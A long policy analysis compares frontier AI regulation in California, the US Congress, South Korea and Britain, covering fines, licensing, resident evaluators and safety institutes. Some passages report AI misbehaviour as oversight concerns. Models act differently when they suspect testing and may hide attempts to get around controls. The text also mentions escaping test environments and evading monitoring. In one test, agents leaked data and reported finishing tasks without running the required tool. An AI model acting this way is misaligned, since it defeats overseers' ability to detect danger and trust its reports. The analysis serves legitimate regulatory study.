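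States have similar laws. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in June, partly under the state's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices. The attorney general accused them of ignoring safety warnings and putting children at risk, so that case concerns a product in use. In California, the attorney general can seek up to $2,500 for each violation of the unfair competition law, and courts have sometimes counted each misled customer as a separate violation. On that basis, penalties for misleading 400 customers could reach $1 million, the maximum under SB 53.

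Private groups can also use the Californian law. On 12 November, Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs want the court to block further development of the most advanced models, and that they cite company leaders' warnings that AI could threaten humanity.

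In this suit, the nonprofits are asking for much more than the FTC normally would. A deception case holds a company to something it told its customers, but here they argue that developing such models is itself an unfair business practice. The executives' warnings help show that the companies knew of the danger, but they are not promises to stop. The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost money or property themselves, and a judge may be reluctant to decide national AI policy under a law that courts mostly apply to false advertising and unfair sales methods. If the suit survives the early motions to dismiss, it is therefore more likely to produce evidence about the companies than to halt development.

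Consumer law gives companies an incentive to promise less, because a precise commitment to test every model for three weeks is easier to enforce than a statement that safety is a priority, which is too vague to be false. SB 53 partly corrects this by forcing large developers to publish something on each required subject, although it doesn't specify how precise it must be. In July the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that companies were publishing fuller frameworks as legal deadlines approached, but that some still lacked numerical thresholds and truly independent audits.

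### Nine minutes of revenue

SB 53's fine is very small for the companies it covers. There are 525,600 minutes in a year, so a company with annual revenue of $60 billion earns about

$60 billion ÷ 525,600 ≈ $114,000 per minute.

The maximum fine for one violation is then

$1,000,000 ÷ $114,000 ≈ 8.8 minutes

of revenue. New York's $3 million is worth about 26 minutes, while the European maximum of $1.8 billion for the same company is worth about eleven days. Several violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety could cost it customers or lead to lawsuits from shareholders. But if keeping a promise means delaying a model by a month, the fine alone gives the company almost no reason to keep it.

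The state also has trouble discovering violations. No California agency tests the models, and SB 53 gives the Office of Emergency Services no right to inspect a company or demand access to a model. The attorney general has to rely on what companies publish or report, on whistleblowers, and on subpoenas once there is something to investigate. A company that follows an inadequate test plan complies with the law even if the test misses a dangerous capability. According to Stanford Law School's analysis, SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions", but managing catastrophic risk would require proven capabilities and verified compliance.

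### The case for disclosure

The best defence of SB 53 is that little is known yet about the right standard. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) warn that a legislature that acts too early may lock in rules that don't work, while one that waits may leave the public exposed. They argue that SB 53 eases this dilemma by making companies, which have most of the expertise, explain their methods and produce evidence for later laws. The burden is low because the largest developers already had frameworks when the act passed. One of the report's writers has since joined Anthropic and one of its advisers has joined OpenAI, but the report also recommends stronger assessment of models and fuller incident reporting.

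The argument for requiring disclosure rather than particular tests was strong in 2025. If California had prescribed particular tests then, some would already be obsolete, as Anthropic found with its quick tests of biological knowledge. A disclosure law also makes other laws more useful, because prosecutors can check whether a company has kept its published promises.

But the Hugging Face break-in counts against SB 53 even if the law's purpose is to collect evidence, because the law did not require a report on one of the most informative incidents of its first year. The assessments of internal use are confidential, so outside researchers can't learn from them either. From January 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual summary of the incidents it has reviewed, without naming companies. That summary may contain little if companies did not have to report the incidents of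 2026.

California is now considering standards that the state would write itself. On 18 November, Governor Newsom's office recommended that the state set baseline standards, require independent testing both during training and before release, and gain the power to order an emergency shutdown (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom had already signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent organisations that assess AI models, and AB 1405, which sets up a register of AI auditors. The new recommendations would make independent checks compulsory for developers. In early December, Wolffe reported in *Newsom moves to speed up new AI safety rules* (2026) that Newsom also planned an order to let agencies prepare for new rules before the legislature passed them.

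On 7 December Bauer-Kahan introduced Assembly Bill 1, which would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from more than 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, require companies to report loss-of-control incidents like those of the summer, and let a state agency shut down models in an emergency. *RTFB* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a commentary that supports the bill, also describes a more aggressive one, SB 27, which would limit how much computing power developers can devote to using AI for AI research and delay the use of new models for that purpose. Some of these ideas resemble those in the bill Newsom vetoed in 2024. Newsom still says the veto was right for its time. He leaves office in January, so his successor will decide whether to sign the new bills.

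## Bills in Congress: approval before release and evaluators inside companies

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three main proposals to regulate frontier AI: Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, and the SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft by three House members. None is law. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. CAISI, the department's current testing centre, has no power to block models.

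Unfinished bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats will then control both chambers, with at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). They would still need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, and eleven, plus up to 31 House Republicans, to override a veto by President Trump. Some Republican support is likely. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chair of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, backs a kill switch for models that "go rogue", according to *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026).

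### A plan to test first and regulate later

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, took a more gradual approach in an earlier bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, introduced in September 2025. The bill would have given the Department of Energy, which runs the nuclear weapons laboratories, 90 days to set up a testing programme for models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Developers would have had to take part before deploying such a model, or pay at least $1 million a day.

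The bill would not have required a passing result on the tests, which were meant to give Congress "empirical data, lessons, and insights" for later rules, according to the text reproduced in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). Within 360 days, the department would have sent Congress a plan for permanent oversight. The version on Congress.wiki requires this plan to recommend standards, certification procedures and licensing requirements, and to analyse whether models had shown signs of scheming or copying themselves. *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act*, an analysis by MIRI, a nonprofit that warns about superintelligence, notes that the department could also have considered nationalisation.

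The Senate sent the bill to its Commerce Committee on 29 September 2025, the last step listed in Legisletter's *S. 2938* (2025). If Congress had passed it by the end of 2025, the department's plan would be due about now. The three newer proposals would create a regulator without waiting for such a study.

### Three designs for a regulator

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft by Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican. The two introduced it as a bill on 23 July with four co-sponsors from both parties. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace* (2026) notes that this was only seven weeks after the draft. The July version used a threshold of 10²⁶ operations and required developers to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours.

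The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026) sets out the other duties in that version. Developers would publish a report on a new or substantially modified model no later than its deployment, covering its capabilities, intended uses and risks. Large developers would also report catastrophic risks from their models, including risks from internal use, to an under secretary of commerce. The maximum fine was $1 million per violation per day. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in about $164 million a day, so it could pay such a fine for months without much difficulty. The department's power to suspend a model's development or deployment, which the Foundation for American Innovation describes, would be a stronger deterrent.

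The July bill would also override new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models, though it would override less state law than the parent draft. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called that draft the best federal framework yet proposed, but harmful on balance because it overrode so much state law. Trahan's November revision sets a federal minimum that states can exceed. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the revision also adds a category of catastrophic risk for AI that improves itself. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised bill, though Trahan is still talking to him. The July bill is still pending in committee, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026).

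Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December. The press release, carried by Targeted News Service, presents the bill as "commonsense regulations" for the most advanced and dangerous AI development. The bill would create a full licensing system, so developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect formalise the administration's current practice. The Center for American Progress describes how OpenAI held back GPT-5.6 under that practice.

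The SAFE AI Act (Safe and Accountable Federal Evaluations of Artificial Intelligence) is the strictest of the three bills and the only one with sponsors from both parties. Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy published an outline of it on 19 November. The government would set safety standards for models, and its own evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before both internal and external deployment. The commerce secretary could block a model that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Companies that broke the rules would face civil penalties, and developers would be liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties.

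| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Trahan | Schiff | Beyer, Jacobs and Maloy |
| Who tests | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside companies |
| When | Audits, and a public report by deployment (July version) | Before release | Before internal or external deployment |
| What the developer needs | No binding federal standard to meet | Government approval | Compliance with federal standards |
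| Stronger state laws | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |

The draft SAFE AI Act would also let CAISI require companies to keep to "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities", or to limit inputs to development, such as computing power. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost as soon as the SAFE AI Act passed, but most of its other measures would take 18 months to start. If the length of the cyber tasks that models can complete kept doubling every five months, it would grow by a factor of

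2^(18/5) ≈ 12

between the act's passage and the start of most of its rules. A regulator would therefore have to write standards for models much more capable than any it had tested. Emergency orders would help in the meantime, but only if officials learned of a danger before the routine inspections and reports began.

### One model seeks approval

In outline, under the MONITOR Act the developer asks for approval, an independent organisation evaluates the model, and the government decides. The example below, about an imaginary model called Heron, shows how much depends on points that this outline leaves open. The dates and results below are invented.

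The developer finishes training Heron in January. Approval is a condition of release, so employees can presumably start using the model immediately. In February the company wants to offer it to 20 trusted partners. If a limited preview does not count as release, the company could earn money from Heron for months before applying for approval, as Anthropic could have done with Claude Mythos Preview. If a preview does count, partners that want to use Heron to find flaws in their software must wait for the regulator to approve it.

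If a company seeking approval chooses and pays the verification organisation that does the tests, it may look for a lenient one. A regulator could avoid this problem by assigning evaluators at random, and companies could still pay for the work through a common fee.

The evaluators find that Heron, with its safeguards off, can break into a well-defended practice network in nine out of twelve attempts. With the safeguards on, it refuses 95% of requests for help with such attacks. Whether Heron should pass depends on the standard. A standard for dangerous abilities would rule it out, while a standard for the finished product might allow it. Even the 95% is less reassuring than it sounds. If each request had an independent 5% chance of success, the chance that at least one of 20 requests would succeed is

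1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%.

Suppose the regulator asks for stronger safeguards on 1 April and has still not decided whether to approve the model by 1 May. If silence counted as approval, the company would be protected from endless delay, but an overworked agency might let a dangerous model through. If silence counted as refusal, a staff shortage could block a model that nobody had decided to ban. A reasonable compromise would be a firm deadline with one extension, for which the regulator had to give reasons.

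The regulator approves Heron in June, and in July the company trains it further, making it much better at biology. If the licence covered only the original version, the company would have to apply again, possibly for every small update, but a licence for all later versions would soon leave the June tests out of date. The July FRONTIER bill used "substantially modified" for its public reports, and a licence needs a similar phrase with a measurable definition.

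If the regulator had refused approval, the company could still have used Heron internally, for instance to train a successor, unless the government also had power over internal use.

### What an evaluator inside the company can see

Someone testing a finished model sees its answers and actions during the test. Resident evaluators under the SAFE AI Act could also see how the developer made the model and what the model has done in ordinary work, if the final text gives them access to the records.

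Placing evaluators inside companies would help with models that suspect they are being tested, as Claude Mythos 5.2 often did in Britain. A resident evaluator could compare a model's behaviour in tests with logs of employees' everyday use, where the model has less reason to suspect a test. A large difference would be a warning sign that an outside tester could easily miss.

Evaluators can also learn from earlier versions of the model. If one version tried to get around its controls and the next did not, the developer may have fixed the cause or only taught the model to hide the behaviour. The finished model could look the same in both cases, but training records and tests on intermediate versions would help evaluators tell which had happened.

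Evaluators could also check facts that no test of a model reveals, such as who can copy the weights, whether the test environment is really cut off from the internet, and whether managers overrule safety staff. The draft's limits on growth depend on this kind of access, because a single test shows how capable a model is but not how quickly its developer got there or whether humans reviewed the work of the AI that helped build it.

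Other industries already have inspectors on site. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) compares evaluators inside AI companies with the Pentagon staff who work in contractors' factories, and also cites federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants. In *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (2026), Senator Schiff called independent monitors inside AI companies "one of the most promising suggestions" and wanted legislation to require them at every company.

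Placing evaluators inside companies has risks. Inspectors who share an office with a company for years may begin to think like its employees, which is one reason the Nuclear Regulatory Commission limits how long its inspectors can stay at one plant. Evaluators would also add to the number of people with access to valuable secrets. And the problems they find might not be fixed. Federal Reserve supervisors identified serious weaknesses at Silicon Valley Bank before it collapsed in 2023, but did not make the bank fix them in time. The SAFE AI Act's power to block a model would therefore matter even if its evaluators were excellent.

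### The case for approval and the objections

The main argument for requiring approval is that some mistakes are irreversible, such as publishing a dangerous model's weights. The developer profits from an early release, while other people bear much of the risk. In the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Maloy says companies should be able to show that they have "done their homework" before wide use.

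Industry critics worry about delay and the burden of inspections. The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* quotes one who complained of the "aggressive auditing regime" in the Great American AI Act, a milder requirement than approval before release. Delay can also reduce safety, because a model that is good at finding software flaws can help defenders repair them. A licensing law could limit this harm by letting defenders use a model early under supervision, but it would be harder to avoid delaying useful models that turn out to be harmless.

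Supporters of the FRONTIER Act think that independent verifiers can keep up with AI better than fixed rules can. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, which promotes such verifiers, says in a statement carried by Capitol Releases that "trying to write the perfect rules and freezing them in place won't work". This is a good argument for updating tests often, but a weaker one against requiring approval before release, since a regulator can also change its tests between applications.

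Licences can protect large companies, which have lawyers and enough money to wait, from smaller rivals. The compute threshold limits this effect because few small firms can pay for so much training, and the July FRONTIER bill put extra duties on large developers. But a start-up that did cross the threshold might run out of money during a long review, so it would need a deadline more than larger rivals would. Large companies may also try to shape the rules. Anthropic circulated a draft bill to lawmakers, and Politico published it in October. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) argues that the draft is weaker than the FRONTIER Act and might make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. If so, at least one leading developer seems to expect to lose more from strict approval than it would gain from having fewer competitors.

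The shortage of qualified staff is a more serious problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), discussing a proposal by OpenAI for federal rules, warns that a gate before release binds only "in proportion to CAISI's capacity". A rough calculation suggests how much capacity the SAFE AI Act might need. Suppose five developers each bring eight models or major updates a year to internal or external deployment, and each takes ten people six weeks to test:

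5 × 8 × 10 × 6 = 2,400 person-weeks

At 46 working weeks a year, that is about 52 full-time evaluators. Britain's institute already has about twice as many technical staff, so the number is achievable. But the government would need more people to write standards, investigate incidents and handle rushes of work, and it would have to compete with the companies' salaries.

Private verifiers would not solve the shortage, since they would recruit from the same small group. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than building a private industry from scratch, because there are only about five leading developers. That favours the SAFE AI Act's design over the other two. But demand for private auditors is already rising, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire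 external auditors.

The SAFE AI Act would give the commerce secretary a veto over releases, which a secretary could also use for political ends, such as punishing a company that had criticised the president. The sponsors promise "strong government oversight and due process". Written reasons and a quick appeal would make it harder to refuse a model on political grounds, and a published report by independent evaluators would let the court compare the secretary's reasons with their findings. Even a flawed statute could improve on the present system, in which officials delay models under secret criteria.

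An appeal would do less to prevent the opposite abuse, in which officials approve a dangerous model because its developer is a political ally. A company that is refused can sue, but the people put at risk by a lax approval may not find out about it and may have no right to challenge it. Congress could require the regulator to publish the test results behind each approval, except for details that would help attackers.

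Critics also fear that requiring approval would help China. While an American developer waited, a Chinese competitor could publish its weights from abroad, and American users could download them. The Alliance for a Better Future, which supports the FRONTIER Act, replies in the Capitol Releases collection that the bill protects Americans "while preserving America's leadership in AI". That is plausible for a short review before release, because the developer can continue its research during the review. It is less convincing for the SAFE AI Act's limits on growth, which could slow the research itself. Those limits would be much easier to defend if China accepted similar ones and each country could verify that the other was complying.

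## South Korea: a safety institute named in statute

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, has an article on the country's AI safety institute. Neither the British nor the American institute has such a basis in law. The act also sets duties for developers of very large models, but the science ministry enforces them. The institute still needs a developer's consent to test an unreleased model.

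### The institute and its article

The institute opened on 27 November 2024, a month before the National Assembly passed the act that names it. It opened as an affiliate of the Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute (ETRI), a government-funded laboratory. Its director, Kim Myung-joo, said at the opening that it would be "a collaborative institution, not a regulatory agency", according to The Asia Business Daily's *Kim Myung-joo, Inaugural Director, "Active International Cooperation"*.

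Under Article 12 of the act, the science minister may operate a safety institute and the government may pay for it. The institute's tasks are to analyse risks, research policy, evaluation methods and technical standards, work with other countries, and help with the act's safety duties for large models. The risks in the Korea AI Safety Institute's *AI Safety Assessment* include models that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons and models that could get around human oversight. The institute's tasks are all research or support, and the articles on developers' duties, investigations and fines come much later, in other chapters of the official English text (Ministry of Science and ICT, 2026).

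Article 12 gives the institute limited protection. Only the National Assembly can repeal it, whereas a British government could close AISI without asking Parliament. But because the article uses the word "may", it does not oblige the minister to keep the institute running, and it guarantees no particular budget or number of staff. A minister could therefore cut the institute's funding without changing the law.

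The institute began with eight people seconded from ETRI and planned to grow to about 30. In September 2026, only six people were doing technical evaluations, compared with 200 in Britain and 34 in the United States, according to Edaily's *AI 안전 평가 인력 英 200명·美 34명…한국은 고작 ‘6명’* (2026). The British figure may include other staff, since Britain's AISI counted "more than 100" technical staff in June, but even 100 would be far more than South Korea's six.

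Funding is also short. For 2027 the ministry planned to spend 27.4 billion won (about $18 million) on AI safety and trust, and more than 6 trillion won on AI performance and infrastructure (Edaily's *與이주희 "AI 가속페달만 밟나" 질타…과기부, 12월 안전대책 발표(종합)* (2026)). Safety and trust would get about 0.3% of the ministry's whole budget, which 박 (2026), in *AI 침해·해킹 지속되는데…안전 예산, 성능·인프라와 224배 격차*, put at 9.43 trillion won. The institute probably has to share that money with other programmes.

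Japan's government, by contrast, set up an AI safety institute in February 2024 by administrative decision, inside a public agency that promotes information technology. The institute brings together several ministries and publishes voluntary guidance for companies on how to evaluate and attack-test AI systems. It has no enforcement powers, and Japan's AI law of 2025 contains no fines. Yet Edaily found that the Korean institute, despite its basis in statute, had much less money and computing power than the Japanese one.

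### Large models, high-impact uses and labels

The AI Basic Act combines 19 earlier bills, according to the OECD's *Basic Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and much of it promotes the industry. The chapter on developing AI technology and business has 17 articles. Only Article 32 deals with the safety of very large models, which the act calls "high-performance" AI.

Under Article 32, the developer of such a model must identify, assess and reduce the model's risks throughout its lifecycle. The developer must also have a system for monitoring and responding to safety incidents, and must send the results of this work to the science minister, according to a summary of the law by NYCU, a Taiwanese university. The ministry sets the details by decree and notice. Baker Botts' *South Korean Ministry of Science and ICT Issues Package of Regulations* describes a draft notice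 that would add reporting deadlines.

Other duties depend on what people use an AI system for, whatever its size. CSET's English translation, *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (2025), lists ten areas of "high-impact" use, including drinking water, medical devices, nuclear plants, hiring, loans and the assessment of schoolchildren. The government can add more by decree. Before launch, a company must check whether its product falls into one of these areas, and can ask the minister to confirm. If the product is covered, the company must manage the risks, be able to explain the main criteria behind the system's results, protect users and name the people who supervise the system.

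An AI system on the list counts as high-impact only if it also has a serious effect. The lawyer 이근우 (2026), in *'고영향 AI'라는 낯선 이름*, compares software that corrects typing errors in a job application with software that ranks the applicants. Only the ranking software in effect decides who is rejected, even if a manager simply approves its ranking. The government took a narrower view in January, when it limited the category to fully automated systems and thought that no service in the country qualified.

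The act also requires companies to label AI output. Realistic fake images, video and sound must carry a clear notice, while an invisible mark in the file is enough for other material. Companies seem to find this requirement the most confusing part of the law. By late September, 212 of the 461 online queries to the ministry's help desk concerned transparency, according to *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전* (조, 2026).

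These categories can overlap. A hospital's diagnostic system could be high-impact because of its use and high-performance because of the model inside it. Both sets of duties would then apply, according to the Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act*.

### A threshold that no model met

Article 32 leaves the compute threshold to a decree. The ministry chose 10²⁶ operations, the same threshold as California's and ten times the EU's, and added risk-based criteria. It consulted on a draft in late 2025 and kept it largely unchanged, according to *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025).

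*South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026) reported that the government believed no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria when the act took effect. Even so, officials called the safety duties for frontier AI a world first. That claim is doubtful because the European duties had applied to new models since August 2025 and California's law had taken effect three weeks before Korea's.

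The compute figure alone can hardly explain why no model qualified. California's law uses the same figure, and OpenAI and Anthropic have both published documents to comply with it. The additional criteria may have excluded their models, or the ministry may have been unable to tell how much compute the models had used, because developers seldom publish this. The assessment also dates from January, before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra.

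Korean models are much further from the threshold. LG's EXAONE 4.0 has a version with 32 billion parameters. If LG had trained it on 15 trillion tokens, a figure chosen for illustration, it would have used

6 × (3.2 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) ≈ 2.9 × 10²⁴ operations,

about a thirty-fifth of the threshold. Some Korean models are larger, but the country's developers are clearly not at the frontier. In October researchers at Seoul National University published a comparison on Korean-language tasks, where Korean companies might expect an advantage. Foreign models came first in all seven areas, with leads over the best Korean model of up to 23.6 percentage points (서 (2026), in *'국산 vs 외산' 서울대 AI 한국어 능력 평가 결과 'GPT·클로드 판정승'*). Size does not fully explain this, because a Google model with 31 billion parameters was the best at following instructions.

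For now, Article 32 places no burden on Korean developers and mainly affects foreign companies. Baker Botts notes that the act applies to conduct abroad if it affects the Korean market. Large foreign companies may also have to appoint a representative in Korea. One of the conditions listed by the US International Trade Administration is an average of a million daily users in the country. A representative would give officials a local contact, but Korean inspectors, like British ones, have no authority over training in the United States, so the ministry would depend heavily on the companies' own reports.

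The rule may matter more within South Korea later. The government plans to start a 4.7 trillion won frontier AI programme in March 2027 (Lee (2026), in *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*). If it succeeds, the first Korean model above the threshold could be state-funded. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, has argued that a leading country can slow down but one that is catching up should not, though he also wants brakes that work (박 (2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “AI 속도조절 'No'…빠르고 더 안전하게 프론티어까지”*). Safety duties are easier to write before such a project has a budget and a deadline, which is a good reason to have the rule even if it covers no models yet.

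ITIF's *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), from a Washington think tank that favours light regulation, criticised the act's "blunt regulatory triggers". The extra criteria partly address this criticism by keeping a large but harmless model out of scope, but they also make it harder for a developer to predict whether its model will be covered.

### What the ministry can do

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea* explains that the science minister is responsible both for enforcing the act and for operating the institute. The powers over companies belong to the minister alone:

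| | Safety institute | Science ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Research risks and test methods | Yes | Through the institute |
| Receive safety results for very large models | No right of its own | Yes |
| Investigate a suspected breach | No | Yes |
| Order a company to stop or correct a breach | No | Yes |
| Impose a fine | No | Up to 30 million won |

A foreign developer that refuses to let the institute test a new model breaks no rule, so the ministry cannot punish the refusal. If the model is above the threshold and the developer has not assessed its risks, the ministry can investigate and order the developer to assess them. It can fine the developer for the missing assessment only if the developer ignores that order. Chambers' *Korea Releases Draft Enforcement Decree of the AI Framework Act* gives two other grounds for a fine: failing to tell users about AI as the transparency rules require,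 and failing to appoint a representative.

The ministry would be in a weaker position if the developer had assessed the risks properly and found them to be high, because Article 32 requires the developer to reduce them but does not say how far. The ministry's power to order a developer to stop a breach is therefore narrower than the European Commission's general power to block a dangerous model.

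The maximum fine is about $20,300. A company with annual revenue of $60 billion takes in that amount in about 11 seconds, and California's maximum fine in almost nine minutes. The act sets no criminal penalties for a developer that ignores an order. A large company might still obey to avoid bad publicity or protect its government contracts, but it would not obey just to avoid the fine.

Even this fine is on hold, because the ministry promised not to investigate or fine companies, except in exceptional cases, for a grace period of at least a year. The period runs until at least January 2027, and the ministry may extend it. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* argues that the decree neutralises the law by postponing its consequences and narrowing its reach. That is a fair description of enforcement, but the ministry rejected calls to suspend the duties themselves,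 so a company that ignores them is already breaking the law. In Jie's report, the deputy minister Kim Kyeong-man defended the act as a starting point, saying "we needed a foundation to keep the discussion going".

### Forty-two models and one detailed report

The institute has worked by agreement so far. Between January 2025 and April 2026 it evaluated 42 Korean and foreign models, according to ZDNet Korea's *'깜깜이' 평가 벗는다* (2026). If six evaluators had worked on nothing else for those 16 months, each model would have received

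6 × 16 ÷ 42 ≈ 2.3 person-months.

That is enough to run a set of standard tests, but probably not to build something like AISI's practice network for each model.

Outsiders have seen little of the results beyond those for Kanana, a model from the Korean company Kakao. Kim said in January 2025 that the results would stay confidential, according to The Asia Business Daily's *AI Safety Research Director*. In May 2026 the institute published a list of the 42 models and what it had tested them for, but no scores. ZDNet Korea reports that some in the industry suspect the institute did not want to reveal how far Korean models, including those in a project led by its own ministry, were behind foreign ones.

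The first report with detailed figures came out on 15 June 2026. It described a joint test with Singapore's institute to see whether AI agents leak sensitive data during ordinary office work. Even without an attack, some agents looked up, passed on or revealed information they should have protected. Agents that did their tasks well did not reliably handle data well. Some also reported finishing a task without running the tool it required.

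A joint test lets small institutes share the work and check whether a result depends on one laboratory's methods. It does not give them more access, since each can still use only what developers allow or have already made public. The joint test report also replaced the models' names with letters, so a company choosing an agent cannot use it to avoid the one that leaks most. Kim promised to publish as much as possible in future unless the developer refuses, and said that some names might remain hidden.

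Access to the leading foreign developers also depends on agreements. The science ministry signed one with Google DeepMind in April 2026 and another with Anthropic on 18 June, which covers testing autonomous agents and testing for misuse in Korean. The institute signed one with OpenAI on 17 June to share evaluation methods and test models with Korean data. Testing in Korean is a sensible speciality, because safeguards may work less well in languages that developers test less. The published aims of these agreements do not include a right to examine every new model before release.

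The United States and China are unlikely to let each other inspect their best models, so a third country might have to do it. Kim has said that Korea would volunteer for this more ambitious role. In 김 (2026), *AI 위험 검증하는 나라로…韓, '제3자 평가국' 노린다*, the director calls this a hope for now, which would require frontier technology and much better testing skills. Six evaluators are too few, and China might not regard an American ally as neutral. Joint testing seems more realistic. In August, Kim told the British officials who coordinate the international evaluation network that Korea would gladly take part if several institutes tested together.

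### Bills to add stronger powers

Lawmakers began trying to amend the act within months. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, counted nine bills between 22 June and 3 August. One, by Kim Sung-won of the conservative People Power Party and nine colleagues, would let the state designate and manage models that could seriously endanger national security or public safety. Another, from the Democratic Party, would make companies set limits in advance on what an AI agent may do.

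The power to designate models would close the most obvious gap in Article 32 by letting officials act on a model's abilities even if it was below the compute threshold. They would need good evidence of those abilities, but the bill's summary does not mention a right for the institute to test a model without consent. In October, when a governing-party member complained at a parliamentary audit that the government was pressing only the accelerator, the ministry said it would publish a safety plan in December.

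## One body or two: whether the tester should also be the regulator

In South Korea, an institute tests models and a ministry enforces the law, while the European AI Office does both jobs. Britain has a respected tester but no regulator for frontier models, so it can still choose either arrangement.

### The designs on offer

The most direct design gives the AI Security Institute (AISI) the power to enforce rules itself. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, a brief from a campaign group that warns of human extinction from AI, proposes three licences. Developers would need one to train a model using more than 10²⁵ operations, and would have to explain how they would shut it down if its risks became unacceptable. Data centres able to perform more than 10¹⁷ operations a second would need another, and would have to track their hardware and check who their customers were. The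 third would cover applications built on a licensed model, which would be approved automatically unless they made the model significantly more capable. An AI Security Board could order a shutdown. Some things would be illegal whatever the model's size, including AI systems that improve other AI systems.

ControlAI points out that the government had already promised to make AISI a statutory body. But such a body need not have any power to give orders, as the South Korean institute shows. The licence for data centres would also change AISI's work considerably. A centre just above the limit would need

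10²⁵ ÷ 10¹⁷ = 10⁸ seconds,

or slightly more than three years, to train one model at the training threshold. About 320 of the older A100 chips can reach that speed. AISI's testers could therefore find themselves in the same organisation as a large licensing office, many of whose clients could not train a frontier model alone.

A petition in May 2025 asked for AISI to evaluate models before release, block those that posed a threat, and place teams inside existing regulators (Parallel Parliament, *Establish the AI Security Institute as a statutory body*, 2025). It had 15 signatures while still open, and Parallel Parliament projected 84 by the deadline, well short of the 10,000 that would have obliged the government to respond. A peer raised the same idea that October, and the minister's answer stressed AISI's commitment to "rigorous, scientific research" (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*,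 2025).

The Tony Blair Institute argued in 2024 that separate bodies should handle testing and regulation. It wanted AISI to have a statutory basis and independence from ministers but no regulatory powers. It thought a new regulator might eventually be necessary and that ministers could hold some powers until then. Its model was the National Data Guardian, who issues guidance on health data while the Information Commissioner's Office enforces the law.

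The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee leaned towards the same view in November 2026. It described AISI as "not a regulator" and wanted to keep the institute's voluntary arrangements alongside new legal powers. These positions fit together best if another body holds the powers and AISI advises it.

### A regulator that works from principles

Ritchie and colleagues proposed a flexible regulator in 2025. The law would set the outcomes that frontier developers must achieve and leave them to decide how. They would have to avoid imposing intolerable risks on society when developing or deploying a model. They would also have to prevent theft of the model and give relevant information to the regulator, to users and to companies that build on it.

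If a model might break out of its test environment, a detailed rule could require developers to train it without an internet connection. Under the safety principle, a developer could keep the connection if it convinced the regulator that its monitoring would stop the model in time. If a later model got around the monitoring, the regulator could demand stronger safeguards without waiting for a rule change.

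The regime would cover models above a compute threshold. The threshold could be fixed at 10²⁶ operations, or it could move, staying at a tenth of the compute used to train the largest current model. If that model used 6 × 10²⁶ operations, the rules would apply from 6 × 10²⁵. A moving threshold keeps the regulator's list short, but training compute grows so quickly that a leading model would drop off the list in less than two years, even if millions of people still used it. Ritchie and colleagues would therefore add other criteria over time, such as number of users or dangerous capabilities.

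They also want the duties to follow the Seoul commitments and the European rules closely, so that companies have less reason to leave the British market.

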